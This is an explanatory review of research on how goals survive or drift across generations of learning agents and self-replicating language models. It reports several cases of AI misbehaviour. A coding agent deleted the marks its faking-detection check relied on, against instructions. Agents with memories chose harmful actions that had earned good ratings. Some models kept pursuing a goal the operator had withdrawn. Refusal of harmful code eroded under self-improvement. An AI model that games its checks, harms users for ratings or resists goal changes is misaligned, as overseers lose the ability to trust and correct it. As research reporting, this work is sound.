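### Survival with learning, evolution, both or neither

Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long populations lasted before they died out. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest on average. Those that only learned came a close second, and those that only evolved were far behind. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original reported no measure of variation between runs. They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps:

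| Population | Average survival in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 | 3.3% |
| Neither (random movement) | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The first two places match the original. Surprisingly, creatures that evolved without learning did worse than creatures that moved at random. This may be because most mutations are harmful and 2,000 steps give selection little time to remove them.

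Adding evolution to learning gained only 61 steps. The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from inheriting a goal, because the creatures that evolved inherited both networks. Measuring the value of the goal alone would require another group that inherited its evaluation network but started life with random actions.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of rules. Populations that used rules and learned but did not evolve lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than populations that used neural networks and both learned and evolved. In this world, using rules instead of networks made more difference to survival than evolution did.

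### How a goal escapes selection

Ackley and Littman also checked which genes stayed constant across a population. Early in a run, the genes that made creatures value nearby food varied little, while the genes for their initial response to food varied more. Later in the run, the pattern reversed.

At first, creatures had to learn to approach food. Those with a faulty evaluation learned the wrong thing and presumably starved, which kept the evaluation genes uniform. Eventually some creatures were born with a tendency to approach food. They ate whether or not they valued food, so a mutation in the evaluation genes did them less harm.

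When an inborn behaviour replaces a learned one, this is an example of the *Baldwin effect*. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in 1987 with simulated networks of 20 connections, in which only one combination of settings was useful. Genes fixed some connections and left others open, and each network had 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. A network with every connection open has about one chance in 1,000 of finding the right combination, while one with ten correct connections and ten open ones has a 62% chance. Partly correct genes were therefore an advantage, and evolution went on to produce networks with every connection correct from birth, which it never did without learning.

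Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect in Ackley and Littman's creatures or measured its strength. They add that a behaviour that is very easy to learn faces little pressure to become inborn. So a goal may stay under selection longest in creatures that learn from it quickly.

Ackley and Littman reported a further effect in very long runs that they called *shielding*. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe it as a well-adapted, hard-wired action network insulating a badly adapted learning network from selection. They say effects of this kind appear after more than three million steps, so their own trials were far too short to test for it.

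Instinct can shield an inherited evaluation from selection because selection acts on what creatures do. Suppose a creature that evaluates food as bad would leave 10% fewer offspring if it had to learn everything, but instinct settles 99 of every 100 decisions. If the harm shrinks in proportion, the disadvantage falls to 0.1%. In a population of fewer than about 1,000, selection can't reliably remove a disadvantage this small, and the evaluation changes at close to the rate expected without selection.

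The protection is limited because the creature keeps learning. One that judges food to be bad gets a discouraging signal each time it approaches a plant, and could unlearn its instinct to approach. If unlearning takes 200 meals and the creature dies after 50, the faulty evaluation does it little harm. If it lives for 500 meals, the fault affects its behaviour and selection can act on the fault again. A changed evaluation can also start to matter when the world changes and the old instinct stops working, because the creature then has to learn afresh from a goal its ancestors didn't have.

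The research agent's notes could shield its goal text in the same way. Suppose the notes come to include a good procedure for every common kind of calculation. Copies that follow these procedures do the right work and pass any test made up of familiar tasks, even if their goal text is garbled. The garbled text matters only on tasks the notes don't cover. A better test would be to remove the notes and see what a copy does with the goal text alone. The equivalent for Ackley and Littman's creatures would be to give late descendants random action networks and see what they learn to do.

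Notes may also make shielding happen sooner. The creatures could not pass on what they had learned, so better instincts depended on the right mutations. In a separate experiment, described in the book *Out of Control*, Ackley and Littman compared this kind of inheritance with one in which offspring received their parents' acquired improvements. With about a million individuals working on hard problems, the second kind produced solutions almost twice as good. An agent that passes its notes to its copies is using the second kind, so a habit can substitute for the goal after a single generation.

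### Why the best reward to inherit can differ from success

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* scores what happens to an agent, and the agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total score. Engineers usually write a reward function that describes the task. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward function would make a learner most successful by a separate measure, which they called fitness. As *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) recounts, they defined the best reward function relative to a fitness measure and a range of environments, and then searched exhaustively for it. In symbols,

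R* = argmax E[F(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from the reward function R, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over environments and chance. The argmax picks the R with the highest average.

The best reward function for an agent can differ from the fitness function used to evaluate it. In the "hungry–thirsty" task, fitness depended only on how much of the time an agent was not hungry, but an agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward functions also rewarded not being thirsty.

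A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. An animal has to find water at one of ten places and then food at one of ten others, and it gets one guess at each per day for 50 days. If it values only food, it learns nothing until it guesses both correctly on the same day. The chance of that is one in 100 each day, or about 40% over the 50 days. If it also values water, it can find the water first, go back there every day, and search for food separately. Its chance of success rises to about 97%, even though fitness still depends only on meals.

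With 5,000 days, an animal of either kind would almost certainly succeed, so valuing water helps mainly because the animal has little time to learn. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in the hungry–thirsty experiments the best reward reflected both regularities shared by all the environments and particular features of how the agent interacted with its environment. A change in the learner can therefore change which reward is best. If agents learn faster with each generation, selection may favour a different inherited goal each time, even though the breeder's measure of success stays the same.

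*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function "aligned with evolution" when maximizing the reward also maximizes fitness. The paper describes evolution as slowly bringing reward and fitness into alignment, but with no clear point at which inherited rewards would stop changing. Selection therefore doesn't ensure that a goal stays the same across generations, even if each generation's goal serves reproduction well.

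There is a way to let the inherited guidance change while holding the best behaviour constant. *Potential-based shaping* gives each situation a value, its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, Φ is the potential, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Suppose γ is 1 and being free of thirst has a potential of 5. The animal gains 5 points when it drinks and loses them when it becomes thirsty again, so it can't profit by drinking over and over. The extra points help it find the water without changing which policy is best in the long run. In one system that *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* covers, the potential is a neural network whose weights evolve.

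For a lineage of agents, this suggests protecting the main reward from mutation and letting only the potential evolve. However, the guarantee applies only to the best policy, so an agent that is still learning may behave differently.

Creatures can learn behavior that harms their population even when their reward never changes. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), creatures inherit learned estimates of how good each action is, while the designers fix the reward, which includes a bonus of 0.2 for every birth. A creature can therefore learn to keep dividing even when this is bad for the population. Ackley found a similar conflict when he edited the genes of his most successful creatures so that they would exploit food sources they had missed. According to *Out of Control*, the edited creatures did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always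 smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations.

### Language models that breed reward functions

Exhaustive search is slow, so later researchers turned to genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs. More recently, language models have written the reward functions instead. Under the breeder conditions of *R²E* (2026), a model receives the two best-performing reward functions so far and writes a new one by combining and altering their parts. Each part must correspond to a recognizable behaviour, such as approaching a target or avoiding collisions.

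Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, instead evolved reward functions without a set task. Each member of their population is a reward function paired with a policy that has trained on it. A generation goes like this:

1. Each new reward function gets a new policy, which trains on it from scratch.
2. The system scores every policy under every reward function.
3. A pair survives only if no other policy scores higher on its reward function and its own policy beats random behaviour.
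4. One language model chooses parents from among the survivors and describes the changes it wants. A second model writes the new reward functions as code.

The requirement to beat random behaviour excludes a goal that gives every outcome the top score, which is the goal Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent would choose. Nearly trivial goals can still survive. In the card game that Bolouri and colleagues used, an agent has nine possible actions. A reward for drawing a card on the first move would be easy to master, but a random policy would earn it only one time in nine. A difficult goal could die out because the policy trained on it had too little training. The survival rule thus favours goals that agents can learn to meet within a fixed amount of training, whether or not those goals resemble the ones their ancestors had.

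Bolouri and colleagues wanted varied policies. Across the card game and three simulated control tasks, the final policies were 1.8 times as diverse, by their measure, as those from a version without the planning model. They then set ten new card tasks, chosen before evolution began, and trained a selector to switch among 15 of the evolved policies. After 10,000 practice games, the selector won more often than not against policies that had trained directly on the new task for 20,000 games. This shows that behaviour learned from other goals can serve a task better than a limited amount of practice at the task itself. It doesn't show a saving in total training, because the comparison leaves out the training that the 15 policies had already received.

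In Ackley and Littman's world, a creature with an altered evaluation still has its inherited instincts, which can protect the new goal from selection. Instincts can't do this in *Habitats*, because each new reward function starts with an untrained policy and has to produce all of its behaviour. Someone who wants selection to keep testing a goal could likewise start each generation of agents without its parents' habits, although every generation would then have to learn the work again. Starting afresh would help preserve the goal only if the agents that pursued it also left the most descendants.

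Unlike the research agent, which can reread its goal text, none of these creatures or policies can examine the goal it inherited. Their goals are also much simpler. A network of 28 weights can assign a high value to being near food, but it can't represent the difference between a correct report and one that reviewers accept.

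## Experiments with language models that reproduce

Researchers have been building neural networks that copy themselves since at least 2018, when Chang and Lipson trained a network to output its own weights while also doing another task, such as classifying images. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) recount in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* that such networks lost their ability to do the other task after some generations, because each copy was slightly wrong. In 2021 Randazzo and colleagues trained networks to correct small errors, so that a slightly altered parent still produced offspring close to the original. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) let 1,000 networks evolve for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to copy its own genetic code, and its success at a classification task determined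 how many offspring it had.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, did the same with language models and tried several ways for a model to reproduce.

### A text that trains the model that copies it

In the simplest version, offspring inherit a text that is also a Python program. Hintze calls this text the genome. Reproduction has four steps:

1. A control program called the box runs the genome in an empty folder, and the genome writes a training script.
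2. The script trains a new language model, from scratch, to answer the phrase "Let there be life!" with the text of the genome.
3. The box gives the new model this phrase and records its answer.
4. The answer becomes the offspring's genome, and the cycle starts again.

The genome thus serves as both a program to run and data to copy, like von Neumann's description. The model writes its answer one character at a time by sampling from its learned probabilities, so it sometimes writes a wrong character, and these errors are the mutations. The box fixes how random the sampling is, so a lineage can usually make fewer errors only by memorizing its genome better. The box also stops offspring from reading their parent's files, because otherwise they could simply copy the parent's model.

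Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which is 1,791 characters long and trains a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If errors are independent, that is about one wrong character in 5,000. All the other offspring were sterile, because almost any change to a program this compact breaks it. One, for example, saved its trained model under the name "ox.tering.model", so the box did not find it.

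Hintze added 1,027 characters of comments, which Python ignores, to test whether offspring inherit harmless errors. One copy had "evs." instead of "ever" in a comment and could still reproduce. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. A goal written into the comments would therefore accumulate errors, like the F in von Neumann's design.

Hintze also asked other models to write a genome of this kind. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and none of 18 smaller or compressed models. The provider's filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model had written the original genome while working as a coding agent.

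### Selection for accurate copies and for fast ones

Hintze next tested whether selection improves copying, starting from a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 comment lines that controlled training settings such as network size and learning speed. Each of the population's 100 members could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. The original copier used 15.6 trillion to train its own model and one trillion for each offspring, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring.

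After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. The population had nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 members of each generation could reproduce. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break between two of the comment lines, which disabled both settings. The first mutation made the network wider, and its carrier produced 12 exact copies among 21 offspring, compared with two among 24 for the original. The second made the model learn faster and raised the figure to 21 out of 25. By the end, all 88 members that could reproduce had both mutations.

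In an earlier run, the box had instead chosen the parents that used the least computation to train their models. One mutant had lost its settings and hardly trained its model, so producing it took almost no computation. It filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. An operator who favours the agents that start copies fastest, without checking that the copies work, risks the same result.

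### What a lineage keeps when nothing selects it

Hintze followed three lineages, each with one member at a time, to see what happens to inherited text with other functions. At each step, a few offspring competed, and the best one replaced the parent even if it was worse.

One lineage had 100 facts in its comments, such as the capital of France. A model trained only on its genome copied all 100 lines but could not answer questions about any of the facts. It could answer them only after Hintze trained it on each question separately. Similarly, a descendant might reproduce a goal perfectly without being able to act on it.

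Selection in this lineage ignored the facts and favoured offspring with a high value of

F = A²/C,

where A is the share of an organism's own offspring that can reproduce and C is the computing cost of a copy. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had changed. At that rate, half of them would have changed after about 700 steps. The model still answered 84 questions correctly, so at least ten of the altered lines still gave the right answer. Most of the errors were in the questions, as in "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" Comparing the texts would therefore have overstated how much knowledge the lineage had lost.

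The second lineage contained an abridged short story, Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master*, which the program copied but never used. The same formula applied. The computation needed for each copy fell from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion, while the story lost its title and many of its letters. Hintze measured its change in meaning with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. After 300 steps, the story's distance from the original was 0.25.

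Hintze describes this as drift, but chance may not fully explain it. Two deletions shortened the story from 2,141 to 1,282 characters, so every later copy took fewer resources to make, and selection favored such copies, as in Tierra.

The third lineage had a controller for a simple game, in which a simulated agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The controller is a table of 64 letters that sets the agent's move in each situation. Here the game score alone decided which offspring continued, provided they could reproduce. The genome also trained its model to vary about four of the 64 letters per copy, while copying the rest as accurately as it could. The score rose from 47.5% to 100% at step 107. The best possible score for an agent without memory is 77.5%, so the lineage had evolved a controller that remembers what it has seen.

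Parts of the copying program deteriorated in the meantime. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy, though resource use did not count in this lineage. At step 97, another mutation damaged the code that varies the controller, leaving that code unable to produce three of the 12 letters.

The controller's success is weak evidence that selection can preserve a goal. The controller is a way of behaving, and selection replaced its original letters with ones that scored better. The aim of catching small blocks was in the box's scoring rule, which the lineage could not change. If Hintze had reversed the rule, the controller would presumably have evolved to catch large blocks. Keeping the scoring outside the lineage protected the aim, but only because the rule measured exactly what Hintze wanted.

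None of these models represents an aim, and each kind of content had only one lineage, so the rates of change may not be typical. The direction of change fits the theory of neutral change.

### Selection on instructions

In another experiment, agents inherited instructions that a capable model could read and follow. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets with 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. The original instructions described an assistant for an arithmetic service and told it to submit its numeric answer. In each round, all the agents received the same problem with five-digit numbers, and each earned 100 units of currency for any answer.

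In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude rewrite its instructions "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the instructions had access to the market's payment rules.

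Averaged over ten runs, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in the market that fined wrong answers and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. An average agent in the second market initially used 309 tokens per problem and lost 209 units per round, so its starting balance of 1,000 lasted less than five rounds. Agents whose instructions asked for fewer words survived longer, but agents got answers right by writing out the steps. By the end, some instructions began "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of the ten runs all the agents descended from a single founder.

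Every agent submitted an answer in every round, so the whole population still followed the original instructions literally. But the answers lost the correctness that had made them useful, as with the hasty research agents that skip doubtful checks.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. If the rise was real, Claude tends to add detail when it rewrites instructions, and this would count as change during transmission in the Price equation. Selection for cheaper agents would then have had to overcome this tendency.

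The experiment used one model, one kind of task and a market that the experimenters designed. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents that give wrong answers would be less likely to succeed where customers check the work.

A goal can be copied perfectly and still die out if the agents that follow it have too few descendants. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents that run on a language model have to find food and can use energy to reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's personality scores with mutations, but all agents in a run receive the same instructions. Under minimal instructions, populations lasted 1,671 time steps on average. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents produced nearly twice as many written objects each but neglected food and reproduction. Those populations lasted 108 steps on average, only slightly longer than the 100 steps a single agent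 could live. There were only five runs under each set of instructions, but the difference is large.

### Populations that switched off mutation

A language model's offspring can also inherit its weights without any training. In Hintze's version, the model writes a program that copies the model's weights, changes a few of them at random and saves the result as the offspring. The offspring then writes a program of its own. Each program also contains a controller for the block-catching game, and a model with a better controller leaves more offspring.

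Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each of the roughly 10,000 weights had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, so about one weight changed per offspring. Most populations at this rate died out in a mutational meltdown. At every rate, the average score of those that could still reproduce rose only from 50% to 57–60%. The controller was less than a third of the text, so most mutations that changed the text changed the copying code and often broke it.

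Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived by stopping mutation. In each, nearly every member that could reproduce wrote the same two characters, "#0", in the middle of the line that changes the weights. Python treats everything after "#" as a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. These copiers took over because none of their offspring had a harmful mutation. Their programs still contained the intact line that sets the mutation rate, but it no longer had any effect, much like the unused description that the self-copiers in Avida carried.

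Hintze then tried to prevent this in 80 further populations by not letting any model identical to its parent reproduce, but all 80 populations died out.

Mutation rates also evolved downwards in Avida, but a program that copies weights can reduce its rate to zero. This protects a goal from new copying errors but preserves existing ones. None of Hintze's populations had come close to a perfect controller.

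A designer can prevent this kind of freezing by always adding a small amount of noise, as Pedersen and colleagues did with networks that generate changes to copies of their own weights and inherit their mutation rates. When they reversed the controls in a pole-balancing task, the differences between networks increased, and all ten populations recovered a perfect score. The noise that allows this recovery would also prevent such a lineage from ever keeping a goal exactly.

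### Rewriting a lost part from its specification

In the experiments so far, mutations were accidents or rewrites with no particular aim. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent system whose language model rewrites inherited parts on purpose. The system has von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller, and the language model takes the place of F, the additional machinery. Unlike von Neumann's F, it can write new versions of the machinery that copies it. A separate component tests the new code, and the constructor installs it and adds it to the description.

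In one run, Xie asked the machine to write a word into a file, although it had no part for handling files. The model wrote such a part, and its third attempt passed the tests. The machine's offspring inherited the new part exactly, but not the file, because offspring receive the description but not the parent's records or results. In an earlier attempt, the model had written a part that could do only that task. Xie corrected this by changing a passage in the model's instructions. These instructions are part of the inherited description, and the model can write a replacement for them too.

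In another run, Xie removed the controller, and the machine could no longer reproduce. The model then received a specification of what a controller must do, but not the old code. Within four minutes the machine had a new controller with a different structure and was reproducing again. Its offspring used the same controller to produce a grandchild, which also inherited it. Xie also wrote a small change to the program that runs the whole machine and had the machine install it in its offspring. The grandchild inherited that change as well.

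The rewritten controller shows that a function can survive the loss of its code if someone still has the specification. In these runs, Xie always supplied the specification. Descendants inherit a description of how each part works, but not of what the machine is for, and Xie acknowledges that tasks and standards of success come from outside. Xie suggests adding specifications to the description in future. Descendants could then check their parts against the specifications, but these would need protection from the model that rewrites the parts.

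As in von Neumann's design, successful reproduction shows that a rewritten controller works, but not that a rewritten goal matches the original. Xie ran each live-model experiment only once, so the results show that these changes are possible but not how reliably they work.

### A parent that teaches its child

The models in Hintze's other experiments encode little besides their own genomes. A general-purpose language model encodes far more than it could write into a genome, so its offspring would have to learn from it. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It was too small to write a working genome on its own, so Hintze first trained it to write one.

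The genome's program has the parent generate a large body of text without a prompt. It then creates a child with the same design and random weights, and trains it to match the parent's next-token predictions throughout that text. At regular intervals, it also trains the child to write the genome. Hintze trained children on between 25 million and 2 billion tokens of text.

From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the genomes the child wrote worked, and many were exact copies. Its other abilities improved much more slowly. Hintze measured them on seven standard tests as

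recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance).

For example, chance is 25% on a test with four possible answers. If the parent scores 55% and the child 35%, recovery is one third. Average recovery was about that high after 2 billion tokens. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 0.41, but a straight line fits the data as well, so more training might raise recovery further.

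The child agreed with its parent most on text like the parent's own samples and less on text further from them. It also retained more of the facts the parent was most confident about. If a parent's concern for some rare situation almost never appears in its unprompted text, a child trained this way would have little chance of learning it. Hintze did not test this for goals or values.

A taught child might therefore reproduce its ancestor's goal exactly but understand it less well. In the research agent's lineage, such a descendant could copy all 1,000 characters of the goal text and still know too little materials science to recognize a failed result. Later generations would probably lose more. If each one kept a third of its parent's margin over chance, about 4% of the original margin would remain after three generations. Hintze measured only one generation but expects further losses because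 repeatedly training models on other models' output degrades them.

Teaching also takes a lot of computing time. Training a child on 2 billion tokens takes about three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on the same card. Copying weights takes far less time and loses nothing, so an agent that only needs more copies of itself has no reason to teach them. Teaching becomes relevant when a successor has a different design from its parent and can't use the parent's weights.

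## Experiments on goals passed between language models

Hintze's models copied their text without treating any of it as a goal. Other researchers have given language models a goal, a safety habit or a preference and measured how much of it survives when a second model takes over, when an agent works from its own records, or when one model trains on another's output. Most of these experiments cover one or two handovers, and few include selection, so they mainly measure the change that the Price equation attributes to transmission.

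### Taking over another agent's work

An agent that takes over a half-finished job usually receives the whole context, including the record of what its predecessor did, so it inherits that behaviour along with the goal.

For the *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike and colleagues had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent one goal, either high profits or low emissions from the companies in its portfolio, and every available stock served one goal at the expense of the other. The agent then received emails and news articles that pressured it toward the other goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score compares this agent with the same model under no pressure. If the unpressured agent puts 80% of its money into stocks that serve its assigned goal and the pressured one only 60%, the score is 0.2.

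Four models released in 2024 each managed the fund for 30 simulated quarters. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". In a harder test, agents first had to pursue the other goal as a temporary means to the real one, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it did not always sell all the old ones.

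Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length, the agents drifted little, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests agents imitate the behaviour in their context, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

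If so, a record left by another agent should affect them too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did start to buy the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's work, and GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Again, most of the differences were not significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift*, by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, tested such handovers with models released up to late 2025. Under pressure, all of them except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with only small fluctuations. The other models were then given the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and each continued it for ten quarters. The researchers measured drift as the share of money in the wrong stocks, counting uninvested money as half wrong. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal completely.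 After a longer record that included a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently did so.

The real goal was in the instructions throughout, and most of the models that failed the longer test could still identify it. They put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A copy of the research agent might similarly check every new result carefully but leave its parent's hasty reports on file. Unclear instructions explain some of these failures. GPT-5-mini recovered completely only when the instructions stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal.

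A record can also lead a model to keep pursuing a goal that the operator has withdrawn. When the experimenters changed the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. An operator who wants to change a lineage's goal may therefore have to remove old records as well as rewrite the instructions.

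Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a second simulation, models had to rank emergency patients by insurance status while messages urged them to rank by medical need. Most models recovered well from GPT-4o mini's drift in this simulation. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Each of these tests has a single handover and no selection among the agents. Over a longer chain, drift could grow or shrink, depending on whether each model adds to the drift in the record it inherits or recovers from it, as GPT-5.1 did, before passing the record on.

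### Notes and memories

An agent can also leave its successor a short note instead of the full record. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* ran 3,680 sessions with three models, in which agents summarized technical documents for a simulated manager. The manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents, but rejected adequate work from the other half five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The sessions also varied in pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement.

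Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in, a shift of about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. Pay and tone made no large difference. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents received these notes and did only the pleasant version of the job. On average, those with notes from the repetitive version expressed the same loss of faith, although the notes rarely mentioned politics, so screening them for political content would have removed little.

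This follow-up included one handover and no selection. It measured answers to a questionnaire, which may not affect how an agent works. Some agents also showed signs of detecting that they were in a study.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger change in an agent's behavior. They use "misevolution" for harmful changes that an agent unintentionally causes while improving itself. One of their agents, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, solved programming problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code in a standard test. With its own strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that yielded harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, and nobody had planted harmful advice among the stored strategies.

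The agent seems to have relied too heavily on its memory. When instructed to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, it refused 66.9% of the requests, still far below its initial refusal rate.

An agent that remembers how its past actions were rated can learn to pursue good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which a sales, service, medical or financial agent had a record of its past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose the kind of action that had received good feedback, even where it harmed the user or the business, but none did so without the memories.

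The change can be sudden. In a simulated customer service job of 100 rounds, the agent behaved steadily for the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. Its conclusion about refunds resembles the research agent's note that reviewers approve reports of confirmed results. The customer service agent used its own memory throughout, so no handover took place, but a copy started from its memory file after round 60 would have inherited the same conclusion.

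Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether experience on easy tasks can undo training for hard ones. Their agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, which lost them 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, using the tool therefore raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. On an easy problem that the agent can solve anyway, using the tool lowers the score by 0.5 points.

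In each of five rounds, the agents worked on easy problems, added the results to their history, and then faced hard problems. One agent had trained with a bonus for using the tool. Its tool use on hard problems fell in every round, from 57.3% at the start to 17.2% at the end. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, while the same model without this training ended at 50.3%. The agent had learned that it could solve easy problems without the tool, and it wrongly applied this to hard ones. A research agent whose first hundred results all hold up could similarly learn that full checks are unnecessary.

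Agents can pick up behaviour from each other as well as from their own past. In another of Han and colleagues' tests, eight agents chose whether to collude. If at least four did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if fewer did, each colluder lost 20%. Other versions required two, six or eight colluders. Every agent could see what the others had done and earned. Training against collusion reduced it at first, but over three rounds it spread again when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it. No agent reproduced in this experiment, so a change in behaviour can spread through a whole population by imitation, without some agents having more offspring than others.

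### Code that agents rewrite

Selection has a clear role in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents edit their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent and repeated these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores on a programming benchmark and few existing offspring.
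2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement, and writes it into its code to make a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The last step keeps only viable offspring. The system produced 80 new agents, and the best score on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents form a branching tree, so the best one is fewer than 80 generations from the first. Only the code around the language model evolved.

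Most of this gain seems to be real skill. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in its selection. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model instead, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the original agent scored 19% with the same model. Selecting agents on a good benchmark can therefore preserve and improve a broader ability than the one the benchmark measures.

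Zhang and colleagues got a different result in another run, which used a weaker measure. They tried to breed agents that would stop faking tool use, in which the language model wrote out a tool's supposed results without running the tool, as it sometimes did. To detect this, their program added a special mark to real tool use in the agent's logs and checked whether the model had imitated the mark in its own text. The score ranged from 0 to 2 and was based on only three programming tasks.

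One agent scored 1.67 by partly reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line, because it had removed the marks that the check depended on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model still invented tool results, but the check could no longer detect them. The system is more likely to choose high-scoring agents as parents, so it would have favoured this edit, whatever led the agent to make it.

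The agents could not see the check's code or change how the system chose parents. They gamed the score less often when the check was hidden than when they could read it, but the goal was still vulnerable because the check relied on logs that the agents' own code produced. Hintze's controllers could not tamper with their game score in this way. A limit on the research agent's computing time would have the same weakness if the operator enforced it by reading the agent's own records of the time it used.

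Selection for performance can also remove a safety behavior that the score doesn't measure. Shao and colleagues used a system called AFlow to improve a coding agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it uses its language model. AFlow ran for 20 rounds and kept the workflow that solved the most programming problems. The share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

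The final workflow produced three answers and chose the best, but its selection step favored detailed answers. The most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful, so the workflow could favor harmful answers even though nothing in it looked dangerous. Programs in Avida lost functions in a similar way when a mutation brought a larger reward for something else.

An agent can also pass on code that was safe only in its original setting. In 25 tests by Shao and colleagues, agents built a tool for a harmless task and could reuse it for a task with a security risk. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. When the agent used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. These tests involve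 one reuse and no selection.

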